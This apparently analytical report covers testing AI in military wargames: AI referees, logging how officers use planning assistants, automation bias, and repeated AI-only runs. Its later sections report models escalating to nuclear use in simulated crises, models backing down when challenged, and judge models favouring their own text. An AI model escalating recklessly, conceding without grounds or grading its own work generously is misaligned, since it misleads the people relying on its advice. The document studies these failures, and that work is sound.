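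When the moves led to a major battle, the instructors decided the outcome and the model filled in the losses. In one report, a landing in southern Taiwan failed and the attackers lost about 70% of two amphibious brigades. The instructors edited out details the model had invented. They also changed some outcomes, for example to make students commit resources to recovering a disabled ship.

All this is sensible in a class, and the participating instructors judged the game a success. A test of a planning tool would need tighter rules. The instructors had not told the model how to choose between the plans, so it generated its own criteria: the balance between risk and decisiveness, the coordination of forces across domains such as sea, air and cyberspace, and the involvement of allies. As the organisers note in War Room, these largely mirror the college's curriculum. A plan can cover all three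 themes and still be no more likely to work, and a language model can easily write such a plan. The students had used a language model to help with their plans. The instructors also used several commercial models, often through their own subscriptions, so different models may have judged teams in different classes.

In a two-week exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College, 61 students played the staff of a division and an AI program played the corps headquarters above them, a role that looks less like refereeing. Thad Weist, an instructor, explains in Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) that the college had only one officer to play the corps, a medical service officer with little experience of targeting. The program sent the students news of the enemy and neighbouring divisions, and assessed the damage from the students' strikes.

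But telling a staff what its strikes destroyed is refereeing, whatever the role is called. The officer in charge also lacked the background to notice a wrong assessment. The organisers fed the program's summaries back into it, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. Weist considers this the exercise's most significant discovery. But the same loop could carry an early mistake forward. If the program wrongly reports on the first day that a rocket battery is gone, its later summaries will describe an enemy without rockets. Weist warns about false damage assessments and about officers who accept them under time pressure. There was also far more to check, because the intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, up from rarely more than three in earlier years.

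Some designers don't let the language model rule on moves. One example is GenWar Sim, part of a project that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory announced in October 2025 (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). The player describes a move in ordinary language, and the software translates it into instructions for AFSIM, an established military simulation. AFSIM then calculates the result from physics-based models, and analysts can trace the calculation. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), GenWar and its sister system SAGE use different safeguards against a language model's tendency to make things up.

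*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) takes the opposite approach. Its designers had a model weave the players' plans "into a cohesive narrative" of the following month, and they considered the model's inventiveness, which they called hallucination by another name, essential. This is a very pure form of free adjudication, and it suits games about politics, which have no simulation to run. But a cohesive story may be unlikely, and asking the referee for a good story does little to ensure that a dull supply problem will stop the brigade.

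GenWar Sim's weak point is more likely to be the translation of players' orders into simulation inputs. If a player writes "cross at the ford after dark" and the software enters the wrong ford, the simulation will precisely calculate the result of the wrong move. The player should therefore see the translated order before the simulation runs. A human still has to rule on moves such as feints, because physics can't determine whether Red's commander believes them.

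The Naval War College also put simulation at the centre of adjudication in Global 21, its largest wargame so far, with more than 700 participants. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk (2026) credit the simulation with making combat results more accurate. Other wargamers at the college have argued in War on the Rocks that more technology doesn't necessarily make a game more rigorous. A computer applies the same rule every time, which removes one source of error, but someone still has to check the rule against trials or past battles.

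### Working rules for the referee

Before the game, the referees and both staffs should have the same sheet of basic facts, such as how many vehicles can cross the ford in an hour. During Pacific Strategy, questions like how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours kept coming up, and the organisers concluded that agreed figures would speed up rulings and prevent disputes.

For every ruling, the referee should log the odds, the roll, the reason and what each side learned. One line is usually enough: "60%, rolled 9, crossed; route marked but river rising; Red hears engines." Without a log, a referee can easily rule on Tuesday that the ford is passable and on Wednesday that it isn't. Analysts also need the log to study the referee as Downes-Martin proposed.

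The model that helps a staff to plan should not judge the result, because it would have the same blind spots as a referee and may favour its own work. Epstein cites research from 2024 which found that language models used as judges tend to favour text they wrote. A model from another company is a better choice, and the tester can reduce the risk further by giving the referee only a list of moves in a standard format instead of the assistant's prose.

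After the game, the tester should rerun a sample of the rulings with the same information and the same die rolls. If an AI referee changes 15% of its outcomes, roughly the rate for Epstein's judges when they decided alone, rerunning 20 rulings has a 96% chance of revealing at least one change. If the referee is human, a second officer can rule on the same moves without seeing the first officer's decisions.

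Finally, the tester should count the rulings behind each conclusion. Suppose the main result is that the staff with the assistant took the bridge intact. That may depend on only two rulings, one that the battalion crossed the ford and another that it reached the bridge before Red could blow it up. If each has a 15% chance of changing on a rerun, the chance that at least one changes is

$$1 - 0.85^2 \approx 0.28.$$

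Those two rulings should go to a panel, even if a single referee handles the rest of the game. Epstein didn't run his panel twice, so nobody knows whether it is more consistent than a single AI. However, removing one of its four members changed fewer than 4% of outcomes on average. If the panel's estimates fall on both sides of the roll, so that some members would have let the battalion cross and others would not, the tester should report that the result could have gone either way.

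## Observing how planners use the AI during play

When planners use an AI assistant in a wargame, someone has to record how they use it. The referee's log shows that a battalion forded a river, but not whether the assistant proposed the ford or an officer thought of it and used the assistant only to write up the order. If the plan fails, the developers need to know whether the assistant gave bad advice or the staff ignored good advice. Few wargames have produced such a record. Scale AI, which sells an assistant called Donovan, describes experiments with AI in American wargames as "weakly instrumented", and most published accounts from 2025 and 2026 are the organisers' own recollections.

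### What to record

A useful log of the bridge game has five kinds of entry:

- **Prompts and answers**, with the time, the version of the model and the standing instructions its developers gave it. In the staff college's mission-analysis trial, the agents' brief had no risk assessment, and Small Wars Journal traces the gap to those instructions. The officers' prompts alone would not have revealed the cause.
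- **The plan before and after each suggestion**, so that analysts can see what changed.
- **Who accepted, altered or rejected the suggestion, and why.** One line is enough, such as "checked against the vehicle list" or "looks fine".
- **The history of each error**: when it entered the plan, when someone first had evidence of it, and when the staff corrected it.
- **Workload**, for example a rating from 1 to 10 by each officer every half hour.

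Software can save the prompts, answers and plans automatically. An observer has to sit with the staff to record their discussions, because officers often decide what to do with a suggestion by talking about it. The organisers should also promise that these records won't affect anyone's marks or career, or officers may use the assistant less than they normally would.

It helps to have the officer write down an answer before seeing the assistant's. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the assistant changed the officer's mind. In a study of American cadets described below, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sorted the possible outcomes into four kinds:

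| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | correct use | automation bias |
| Person rejects it | algorithm aversion | correct rejection |

For numerical answers, the log can also show how far the officer moved. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure, the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}.$$

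Suppose the supply officer first estimates that the brigade needs 200,000 litres of fuel, the assistant estimates 150,000, and the officer settles on 160,000. The weight is (160 − 200)/(150 − 200) = 0.8, so the officer moved 80% of the way towards the assistant's estimate. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. A high weight can be appropriate, because if the brigade does need 150,000 litres, the officer should have moved the whole way.

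Asking planners for their own answer before they see the AI's also changes how they use it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people are less likely to rely too heavily on AI when they decide before seeing its recommendation. A staff that always answers first may therefore use the assistant better in the test than in ordinary work. To measure this effect, the tester can require a first answer on a random half of the questions and compare the quality of the final answers between the halves.

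### Anchoring and justified trust

Planners are anchoring when they stay too close to the first proposal they see. An observer can mistake this for sensible trust in a good tool, because in both cases the staff adopts the assistant's suggestion. An invented log from the bridge game shows the difference.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | Supply officer estimates 200,000 litres of fuel for the first day. |
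| 09:14 | Assistant estimates 150,000. |
| 09:22 | Supply officer checks the vehicle list, finds that she counted one battalion twice, and adopts 150,000. |
| 10:05 | Assistant drafts the order of march, with the bridging equipment behind the fuel trucks. |
| 10:07 | Operations officer accepts the draft. Reason: "Looks fine." |
| 10:40 | Engineer points out that the tanks will wait four hours at the river for the equipment. |
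| 10:45 | Operations officer: "The assistant worked out the timings. Can the equipment drive faster?" |
| 11:15 | Staff moves the equipment to the front. |

The supply officer's trust was justified because she compared the assistant's figure with an independent source and found a mistake in her own figure. If she had accepted 150,000 without checking it, the plan would have contained the same correct number, but only by luck.

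The operations officer accepted the order of march in two minutes without checking it, which was careless. He showed anchoring more clearly after 10:40, when he knew about the problem and tried to repair the draft instead of replacing it. The staff took 35 minutes to correct the error once it had the evidence. This measures anchoring better than the full 68 minutes after he accepted the draft, because nobody had pointed out a problem during the first 33.

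His remark at 10:45 also suggests automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. But people get attached to a colleague's first draft too. To separate the two explanations, the tester could give some staffs the same flawed order of march and tell them the previous shift wrote it. If those staffs take just as long to abandon it, the problem is attachment to first drafts in general, and replacing the assistant won't fix it.

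### How often people follow bad advice

Some of the best measurements of how people use AI advice come from medicine. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert abandoned a correct answer because of inaccurate AI advice. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

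If planners made this mistake at the same rate, a game with 30 logged suggestions would contain about two cases on average, but there would be an 11% chance (0.93³⁰) of seeing none. A tester therefore needs many logged decisions to estimate the rate, and a striking remark from one officer is weak evidence of it.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and gave them 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answers about half as often and were less than half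 as likely to follow mistaken advice from the AI, according to Defense One (2026).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice round they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the comparison group identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The cadets also changed their answers about equally often for the AI (6.5%) and for the human analyst (6.1%). They paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, which is what a commander would want.

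Planners can also trust the AI too little. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage, but explanations of the recommendations reduced the distrust. As an example of how deadly such distrust can be, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

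The results need not conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An officer may hesitate to approve a strike that the AI recommends but accept its order of march without checking it. So a planning game's log has to record the good advice that staff rejected as well as the bad advice they accepted.

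Improving the assistant may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a new version makes fewer mistakes, testers should also look at whether officers have stopped checking it.

### The Army War College games of 2025

In late May 2025, wargamers at the US Army War College used the AI tool Donovan in a week-long game on secret material. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan had no reliable way to calculate, so it guessed at quantities such as movement times. It couldn't reason about geography, which made those guesses worse, and it didn't recall earlier rounds unless its users deliberately managed its memory. Donovan did not improve afterwards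 because the licence contract didn't cover further development.

A guessed movement time is easy to miss. Suppose 240 vehicles set off for a bridge 60 kilometres away at 20 kilometres an hour, and 60 vehicles an hour pass the starting point. The last one arrives after about

$$\frac{60}{20} + \frac{240}{60} = 7 \text{ hours}.$$

If the assistant answers "three hours," it has given the arrival time of the first vehicle. The answer sounds reasonable, and an officer in a hurry could base a plan on it.

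Wilcox and Pfaff don't report the number of questions or errors, so the evidence is only their account as organisers. It is still fairly convincing, because anyone with access to the same version of the AI could ask it for twenty movement times and check them with a calculator. The weaknesses they describe are those of one product in one particular month. Developers can connect a language model to a calculator, a map program and a record of earlier moves, so a tester should check whether they have.

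The next two episodes at the college come from Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for the staffs of large regional headquarters played a game set in the Pacific. Having learned from earlier games, the organisers discouraged the use of AI at the outset. The team with Donovan asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan it recommended looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

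This is the clearest published example of anchoring on an AI's plan in a staff game, and it fits the pattern in the invented log, where a plausible first draft was defended after its flaw had come to light. But the evidence is one remark from one team, and the member may have meant that the plan should stand or may only have been explaining how the team came to adopt it. Staffs have always produced plans they could not supply, and Wilcox and Metcalf don't say whether teams without AI overlooked resources too. They also don't say how long the team took to change the plan after finding the flaw.

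The episode also suggests that withholding the AI at first may not be enough. In the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. A team that only waits for permission to use the assistant may have no plan of its own to compare with the assistant's. A future game could test this by having half the teams write down a rough plan and its resource limits before they switch the assistant on.

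### Can such models reason about the unprecedented?

On 1 July 2025, officers training as Army strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with Donovan to help. At the end, the lead facilitator said that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan ever since it faded from the news. This group had left it out too, and Donovan had not prompted them to consider it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan.

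Wilcox and Metcalf make the sweeping argument that command requires abductive reasoning and that generative AI can't do it. They use "abductive reasoning" to mean drawing inferences about problems that have no precedent. They say generative AI only predicts from what it has seen before, so "no amount of prompting" will produce insights beyond the model's limits.

The episode is poor evidence for this claim because thinking of Taiwan did not require reasoning about the unprecedented. Writers have discussed Taiwan's place in a conflict between China and the United States for decades, and a language model's training data will include much of that discussion. The facilitator was reasoning from experience, since earlier classes had raised Taiwan. The students, who are supposed to be able to reason about the unprecedented, also missed it, so missing it does not show that a machine lacks this ability.

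The claim also did not originate in the exercise. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, which Wilcox co-wrote in the spring of 2025, had already said in nearly the same words that generative AI cannot reason abductively. The April 2026 article on the War College's oral examination of AI models cites the Taiwan episode again but adds no new case. It also attributes the omission to missing training data, whereas Wilcox and Metcalf had described what was missing from the scenario and the students' papers.

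Donovan also ran on an old model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove, so they couldn't have copied the proofs from existing texts. In November 2026, for example, Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that an AI system had settled a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. These proofs refute the general claim that such models can't produce anything new, but they don't show that a model will give good advice in a new kind of crisis. A mathematician can check each step of a proof, while a staff may not learn for weeks whether it overlooked an ally's interests.

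The exercise supports a narrower and more useful finding, that an assistant may accept its users' framing of a problem and may not mention something they have all overlooked. Automation researchers call this an error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The exercise also provides some evidence against anchoring, since the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, although both overlooked the same thing.

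With a saved log, anyone could test the claim properly. They could give the original scenario to a current model ten times with the students' prompts, and ten times with an added question about which interests the scenario leaves out. If Taiwan appears only after the added question, the staff needs a better routine, but not necessarily a better model. To test reasoning about a new situation, the tester could write a crisis between invented countries, hide an important dependency in their geography and trade, and compare how often models and officers find it.

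### Where planners turn to the assistant

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language-model tool in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, draws on surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool most in the early steps, especially mission analysis. They also used it more when working outside their own speciality. An artillery officer, for instance, was much keener to use it when his role was supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own fields, and they often found that the tool gave them information they already had.

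Students used the tool less in the later steps, although those who kept using it reported better answers. These students may have become more skilful, or those who got poor answers may have stopped using it. In small groups, officers often asked one another instead of the tool, and Chapa and Cantu recommend reorganising planning teams around it. They publish no usage figures, numbers of students or survey results, so readers can't tell how large these differences were. The vendor's data could show how often students consulted the tool, but not whether they followed its advice or whether the advice was right.

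It makes sense that officers prefer to ask about unfamiliar subjects, but these are also the subjects where they are least able to spot a mistake. Aich's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* describes this problem at the Marines' Expeditionary Warfare School, where 13 students completed a voluntary course by building AI planning tools, and the school used ten tools in its amphibious planning exercise in early 2026. Students who understood planning well quickly found invented facts and weak assumptions in the AI's output. Weaker planners sometimes missed serious flaws because the product looked polished. Aich helped lead the course and reports impressions without counts, but the observation is consistent with the results for the pathology experts, who relied less on AI as their experience grew.

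A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one answer in ten contains a serious error, that a supply officer catches 80% of errors about supply, and that an artillery officer filling the post catches 30%. If the supply officer asks 10 questions and the artillery officer asks 30, they let through on average

$$10 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad 30 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 = 2.1$$

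errors. The artillery officer asks three times as many questions but passes on more than ten times as many errors. The rates are invented, but a log that records each user's speciality would supply real ones. A headquarters could then decide, for example, that a supply officer must check any supply figure that someone else obtained from the assistant.

### Questioning the machine's answers

The US Army staff college's wargame of November 2025 also gives some idea of how officers checked the work of the AI agent that refereed it. Turns lasted 15 to 25 minutes, and after each answer the officers huddled for 60 to 90 seconds to question and correct the agent. Small Wars Journal reports that, besides making the enemy more lethal, they stopped supply units from moving without orders and restated the situation when the game exceeded the agent's memory.

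These corrections show that the officers didn't accept everything, but not how many errors they missed. Each of the agent's answers would take three to five minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so the huddle was long enough to discuss an answer but not to read it closely. The officers may have read it beforehand or divided it among themselves. Logging the corrections on each turn, then carefully checking all nine answers after the game, would have shown what share of the errors they caught.

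The organisers also say that the groups with AI found 40% more risks and alternative developments than the groups working by hand. They don't explain how they counted, or how many of these risks were real. Playing more turns gives a group more chances to find risks, so the agent may not have made the officers any better at spotting them on a given turn.

*US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) is the college's official account, and every student it quotes helped build the agent. One of them, Regina Ebell, said she had learned to refine the first answer with a series of more precise prompts rather than accept it. This is usually good practice, but a planner who keeps rephrasing a question may also be looking for the answer she already favours. Observers can tell the difference only if a log keeps the discarded answers.

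A second experiment at the college comes closer to documenting justified trust. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, a Small Wars Journal article by an instructor and two students, describes a game in which a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI referee ruled that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength while the enemy fell to 40%. The staff officers thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The AI replied that it had assumed full support from artillery and aircraft, in line with the tables in its reference documents. The officers realised they had assumed much weaker support and reran the turn with different inputs.

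| Artillery | Close air support | Battalion's remaining strength |
|---|---|---|
| full | full | 75% |
| weak | full | 65% |
| full | weak | 70% |
| weak | weak | 55% |

The staff was right to begin with its own judgement, ask for the grounds of the disagreement and find an assumption it could check. The organisers go too far in concluding that the test proved the AI's logic sound. The AI's answers moved in a sensible direction across the reruns, but they would have done so even if every answer were 20 points too favourable. The same article reports that very detailed prompts consistently favoured friendly forces. Each setting was also run only once, so the five-point difference between full and weak air support could be ordinary variation between runs. An officer could have settled the matter by working out the 75% by hand from the tables.

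Asking "Are you sure?" would have been a weaker check. In the US Army War College's oral examinations of early 2026, faculty noted that all four models tended to back down when challenged instead of defending their position. If a model backs down whether or not it was right, the staff can't use its concession to judge the answer. A tester can measure this tendency before a game by challenging twenty correct answers and counting how many the model withdraws.

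The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's experiment of 28 November 2025, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*, used three phases to examine how well AI follows a game's procedures. In the first, AI played the whole game alone and told a coherent story, but made critical procedural mistakes. In the second, people played while AI explained the rules and helped with rulings. The AI taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. Before the third phase, the organisers put the rules into a structured format, and they report significant improvements in following the rules and in the clarity of rulings.

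The first two phases show that an AI that can explain a rule may still break it, so judging an assistant only by talking to it can mislead. Observers should therefore log the explanation and the move separately. The centre published no error counts or numbers of players. Practice may also explain part of the improvement in the third phase. Running the old and new formats on the same set of moves would have shown how much the format contributed.

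### Measuring workload

An officer who misses the assistant's error may trust it too much or may be busy with other problems. These causes need different remedies, and a record of the officer's workload helps observers tell them apart.

The most ambitious attempt to measure workload in an exercise was at Valiant Shield 2026, a large American exercise in the Pacific. According to U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026), researchers fitted battle managers on Guam and F-35 pilots in Japan with wrist sensors. The sensors recorded skin conductivity, movement, temperature and variations in heart rate, which software used to estimate mental workload. To use the sensors in a classified room on Guam, the team had to remove all their wireless parts and connect the sensors by cable.

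The researcher on Guam, Sandro Scielzo, saw workload rise sharply when battle managers talked, moved items on a screen and listened to others at the same time. He marked these peaks on the participants' debriefing timeline so that they could compare moments of overload with drops in performance. A high workload alone does not show that a tool is failing. As the scenarios got harder, participants reported a higher workload, but their teams' cohesion and performance improved.

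The experiment was mainly a test of whether such measurements were possible in a busy headquarters, and it showed that they were. The published account comes from the command that sponsored the work and doesn't report the number of participants or any effect sizes. The software had been validated on pilots, but its accuracy for people at desks is less certain. None of the battle managers or pilots was testing an AI planning assistant, so the results don't show whether such assistants reduce workload.

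A tester could use the method to answer that question when comparing staffs. In the bridge game, officers in both groups would rate their own workload and also wear the sensors, because Scielzo found that some people insist they are fine at breaking point while others exaggerate slight stress. The tester would then compare the times of peak workload with the log of prompts and errors. If the operations officer's workload was low at 10:07, when he accepted the faulty order of march, he had time to check it and didn't. If his workload was at its peak, the staff might do better to have someone else check the assistant's drafts.

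## Running the same game many times with AI players

Few organisations can assemble the same officers for a third play, so a human game normally produces a detailed record of one or two plays. Language models can take every role and repeat the game overnight. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) write that AI players can complete hundreds of plays in hours, compared with dozens over months for human players. These runs can show how a planning assistant's plan fares across many versions of the same battle, including rare ones, but not how officers use the assistant, because no officers take part.

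### Setting up the runs

The tester first fixes the map, the forces, the orders, the refereeing rules and the exact version of the model. For the bridge mission, a program gives one model Blue's plan and another model Red's orders. It passes their moves to the referee and continues until Blue has a crossing or time runs out. A few hundred of these runs form the baseline.

The tester then changes one factor and repeats the same number of runs. The main candidates are:

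- starting forces: Red has a second artillery battery;
- Red's strategy: Red defends the ford instead of the bridge;
- wording: the orders are the same but phrased differently;
- model: another company's model commands Red;
- dice: the game uses a new sequence of random rolls.

If Blue crosses in time in 80% of the baseline runs and in 55% of the runs with the second battery, the tester can attribute the drop to the battery, though some of it may be due to chance. Changing one factor at a time misses effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, the second battery may hurt Blue only when Red defends the ford. If two factors could work together, the tester should run all four combinations.

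If p is the share of n runs in which Blue succeeds, its margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a measured rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.5 points with 1,000. A hundred runs of each version are enough to distinguish 80% from 55%, but not from 77%.

Software faults can distort these shares. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four language models each ran one company in a supply chain, and the software treated a missing answer as an order of zero. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed to answer in 22 of its 288 decisions in the first round, and each failure went into the results as both a decision and a broken rule. In the bridge game, the same fault would make a Red model that keeps timing out look like a cautious commander, so the tester should count missing answers separately.

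### Two plans with the same average

In an invented example, the tester plays each of the brigade's two plans 100 times against the same Red and records how long the brigade takes to secure a usable crossing.

| Plan and event | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Road attack, bridge intact | 80 | 30 |
| Road attack, Red blows up the bridge | 20 | 60 |
| Ford crossing, river low | 50 | 34 |
| Ford crossing, river high | 50 | 38 |

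Both plans take 36 hours on average, but the brigade has a deadline of 48 hours. The road attack misses that deadline in 20% of runs and the ford crossing never does, so the commander should choose the ford. If strong enemy reinforcements were due after 32 hours, the road attack would be better, because in 80% of runs it finishes before they arrive, and the ford crossing never does. The tester should therefore report each plan's average time, how often it meets the commander's deadline, and how bad its worst runs are.

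There is a 64% chance (0.8²) that two human games of the road attack would both go well, and the staff might never see the bridge blown up. Twenty AI runs would miss it only about 1% of the time. Rarer failures need more runs, about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred. Analysts can also read the logs of the bad runs. If Red's scouts spotted the column at the same crossroads in most of them, the staff can change the route.

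### Three sources of spread

Runs of the same game can differ for three reasons. A dice roll may make a river rise in one run but not in another. The model may make a different move in the same situation because language models pick words partly at random. It may also make a different move because someone phrased the same orders differently.

To tell these apart, the tester varies one and holds the other two fixed.

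| Source of spread | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the game | dice | wording, model's random choices |
| Randomness in the model | model's random choices | wording, dice |
| Sensitivity to wording | wording | dice, model's random choices |

The dice rolls are easy to keep the same from one run to the next. A program generates its rolls from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same rolls. Each roll should be tied to a particular event, such as the river's level on turn three. Otherwise one extra shot on turn one would shift every later roll.

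The model's randomness is harder to control. A setting called temperature determines how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero most models give almost the same answer each time they get the same prompt. If users can't change the setting, the tester can run each combination of wording and dice rolls several times and compare the averages, which cancels out much of the model's randomness. An AI referee adds more randomness, so fixed rules are better for these runs.

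Suppose the crossing time has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4 hours when only the dice vary, 3 hours when only the model's choices vary, and 12 hours when only the wording varies. If the three act independently, their squares add up, and the total is

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2 + 12^2} = 13 \text{ hours}.$$

Wording accounts for 144 of the 169 units of variance, or 85%.

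The spread from the dice belongs in the result, because a real river may rise too. The spread from the model's choices is a little like the difference between commanders, though it may be much wider or narrower. The spread from wording is measurement error, since nothing about the battle has changed. Wording causes the most spread in this example, so the tester should try more wordings rather than run one of them a thousand more times.

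### How large the model's randomness can be

After dealing with the missing answers, Amar reran some of the supply-chain games with the same prompts and customer demand. In the games where a fire stopped the supplier's production, the model GPT-6 Luna answered every time in both sets of runs, so only the model's randomness could explain any difference between them. Amar measured how much each company's orders varied relative to customer demand. In one game, this ratio for the factory was 6.9 in the first run and 113.4 in the second.

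This changed the conclusion about the fire. In the first set of runs, the fire had made almost no difference to the factory's average ratio, although a few missing answers had affected the games without a fire. In the second set, the fire multiplied the ratio by about six. Three games per condition were too few to show which result was typical. A supply chain magnifies small early differences, and a wargame may well do the same. If Red commits its reserve on turn two in one run and holds it back in the next, the later turns will have little in common.

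Models also vary in their answers when they make a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models many versions of 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and asked each version five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. The team shuffled the options each time, so their order may explain a little of the disagreement, but the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions in the list in these scenarios.

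The best evidence on how a prompt's wording affects a model's advice is from 2024. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for advice in a crisis over Taiwan. They first ran the same prompt many times and let the answers vary randomly. They then set the temperature to zero to limit that randomness and rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rephrasing could change the advice more than randomness did. A tester who only reran one prompt, however many times, would have missed this effect. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) still found that changing how a program represented information could substantially shift the outcome of repeated games with GPT-5.2. The size of such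 effects varied by model, so testers need to check each one.

The effect of wording is easiest to study when the events leading up to a decision are the same in every run. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixes nine rounds of a crisis in advance and has the model decide only the tenth, varying only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that in this study some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The bridge game could use the same method by stopping just before Red's most important decision, saving the position, and presenting it in ten different wordings.

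### Payne's nuclear crises

Researchers have used AI-only games mostly to study escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models play invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and others gave models and national-security experts the same US-China crisis. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

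In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models led opposing nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent.

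The three cases of all-out nuclear war show why a log must record chance separately from choice. Gemini chose all-out war once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the game turned it into all-out war through a random accident, which had a 5% to 15% chance of happening with each nuclear action. Replaying either turn with the same choices and a new random draw would avoid all-out war at least 85% of the time. Payne reports this clearly, but a reader who saw only the table of outcomes would take GPT-5.2 for the most extreme of the three models. The 95% figure may also include games that reached the threshold only because of an accident.

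Payne's other main finding is that deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its behaviour is more convincing. Its median peak on an escalation scale that ends at 1,000 was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. But the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the stakes and story also differed, as Payne acknowledges. A cleaner test would run each scenario a hundred times with a deadline and a hundred times without.

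Models look much calmer in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, which also included GPT-5.2. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the escalation scenarios, but they threatened it in 8% to 22%. The two studies are hard to compare, because one counts games and the other counts single decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

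$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%.$$

So a model that rarely chooses nuclear weapons could still use them in about half its games. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the games or between the models, which were mostly different versions.

### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected escalation when they had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. In the first version, the players set their own goals and staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one of the states, Red, also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

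League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition. Payne instead suspects that training shapes how readily a model escalates. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the texts the models learn from, which contain far more about threats and resolve than about backing down.

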